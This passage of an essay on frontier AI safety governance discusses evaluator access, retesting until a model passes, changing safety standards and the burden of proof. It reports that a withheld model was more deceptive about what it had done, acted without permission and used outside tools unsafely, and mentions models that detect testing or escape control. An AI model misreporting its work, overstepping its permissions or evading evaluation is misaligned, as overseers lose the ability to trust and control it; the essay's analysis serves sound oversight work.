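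Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Readers who can't see that evidence have to trust Apollo, but that is still better than trusting only OpenAI. The blogger also objects that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators the same access as employees, and that the arrangement gives them less.

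### Changing the claim and changing the standard

In September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes The Wall Street Journal's account of the reasons. Internal tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. This evidence counted against the claim that the model was fit to release, and OpenAI gave up the claim.

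The company hopes to train the same underlying model further and release a later version. This is reasonable, but it affects what a pass would mean. Suppose that a set of tests has a 5% chance of passing a deceptive model, and that developers retrain and retest until something passes. If ten successive versions are all deceptive, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

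1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

A pass on the tenth attempt is therefore a much less severe test than a pass on the first, for the same reason that the hottest of twenty outlets is weak evidence of overheating. Developers can reduce the problem by setting some tests aside and using them only once.

A developer can also get a different verdict by changing the standard. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, the company does not deploy it until the risks have been sufficiently reduced. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Words such as "sufficiently" leave much to judgment, and companies can also rewrite the rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers may update their policies as they come to understand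 the risks better. Policies should be open to revision, because their thresholds are guesses about systems that did not yet exist.

Applying the old and the new standard to the same evidence separates the two kinds of change. GPT-6.1 Astra failed under an unchanged standard. In August, by contrast, OpenAI raised its security requirements for work with its Astra models, and a significant number of training and testing jobs that had been acceptable under the old rules stayed paused until they met the new ones. This too was a change of standard, but it made the standard stricter, and the July incident was a good reason for it.

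Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is harder to judge. Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Critics can fairly say that this weakened the promise just when it had become hard to keep. If a company relaxes its rule whenever the rule is about to constrain it, no event could show that it has broken its promise, much as redefining "tensile strength" protects the theory about threads from refutation.

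A defender can answer that the old pledge depended on an assumption about how other companies would behave. If rivals carry on, a pause by one careful developer may only give the lead to less careful ones, so learning how rivals behave can be a legitimate reason to change a decision about pausing. But it gives no reason to think that a model with inadequate safeguards is safer than before. A company that relaxes a standard should therefore also publish how the model does under the old one, so that readers can see whether the model has improved or only the standard has changed.

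### Who has to prove it?

Tests will often be inconclusive, and the decision then depends on who has the burden of proof. OpenAI has largely accepted that developers do. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports the company's statement that fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems would build their successors without people, should not go ahead "unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI later proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed limit of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits. Outsiders also can't check the company's published figures for its main proposed measure of ability, because they come from internal code.

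Those who think developers should have to prove a system safe argue that developers choose to build it, profit from it and hold most of the evidence about it, while many of the people it could harm never agreed to the risk. If critics had to prove danger first, they would need access that only the developer can give, and the developer would have a reason not to run any test that might show the system is dangerous.

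On the other hand, nobody can prove that a model is safe. Even under ideal conditions, it takes 3 million trials without a failure to support a failure rate of one in a million, and no number of trials is enough if the model can tell when it is being tested. A strict burden of proof on developers could therefore amount to a ban, and people would lose any good the model might have done. Safeguards are also expensive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted whether cutting AI data centres off from the internet would improve safety enough to justify the burden on a company that did it alone. Governments also face Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that anyone who restricts people's freedom owes them a justification.

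Each argument is right about some systems, because how much proof to demand depends on how much harm a failure would cause. A thousand trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The developer should release the model and correct the mistakes if each failure is a misfiled document, but should not release it if each is a break-in at a hospital, even without proof that the failures will happen.

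Whether the decision can be reversed also matters. A developer can offer a doubtful model to a few hundred customers, gather evidence from real use, and withdraw the model with limited harm if problems appear. It can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded copies, and nobody could recall one that had escaped its developers' control. In those cases an inconclusive test should count against going ahead, because the developer couldn't act on a better test later.
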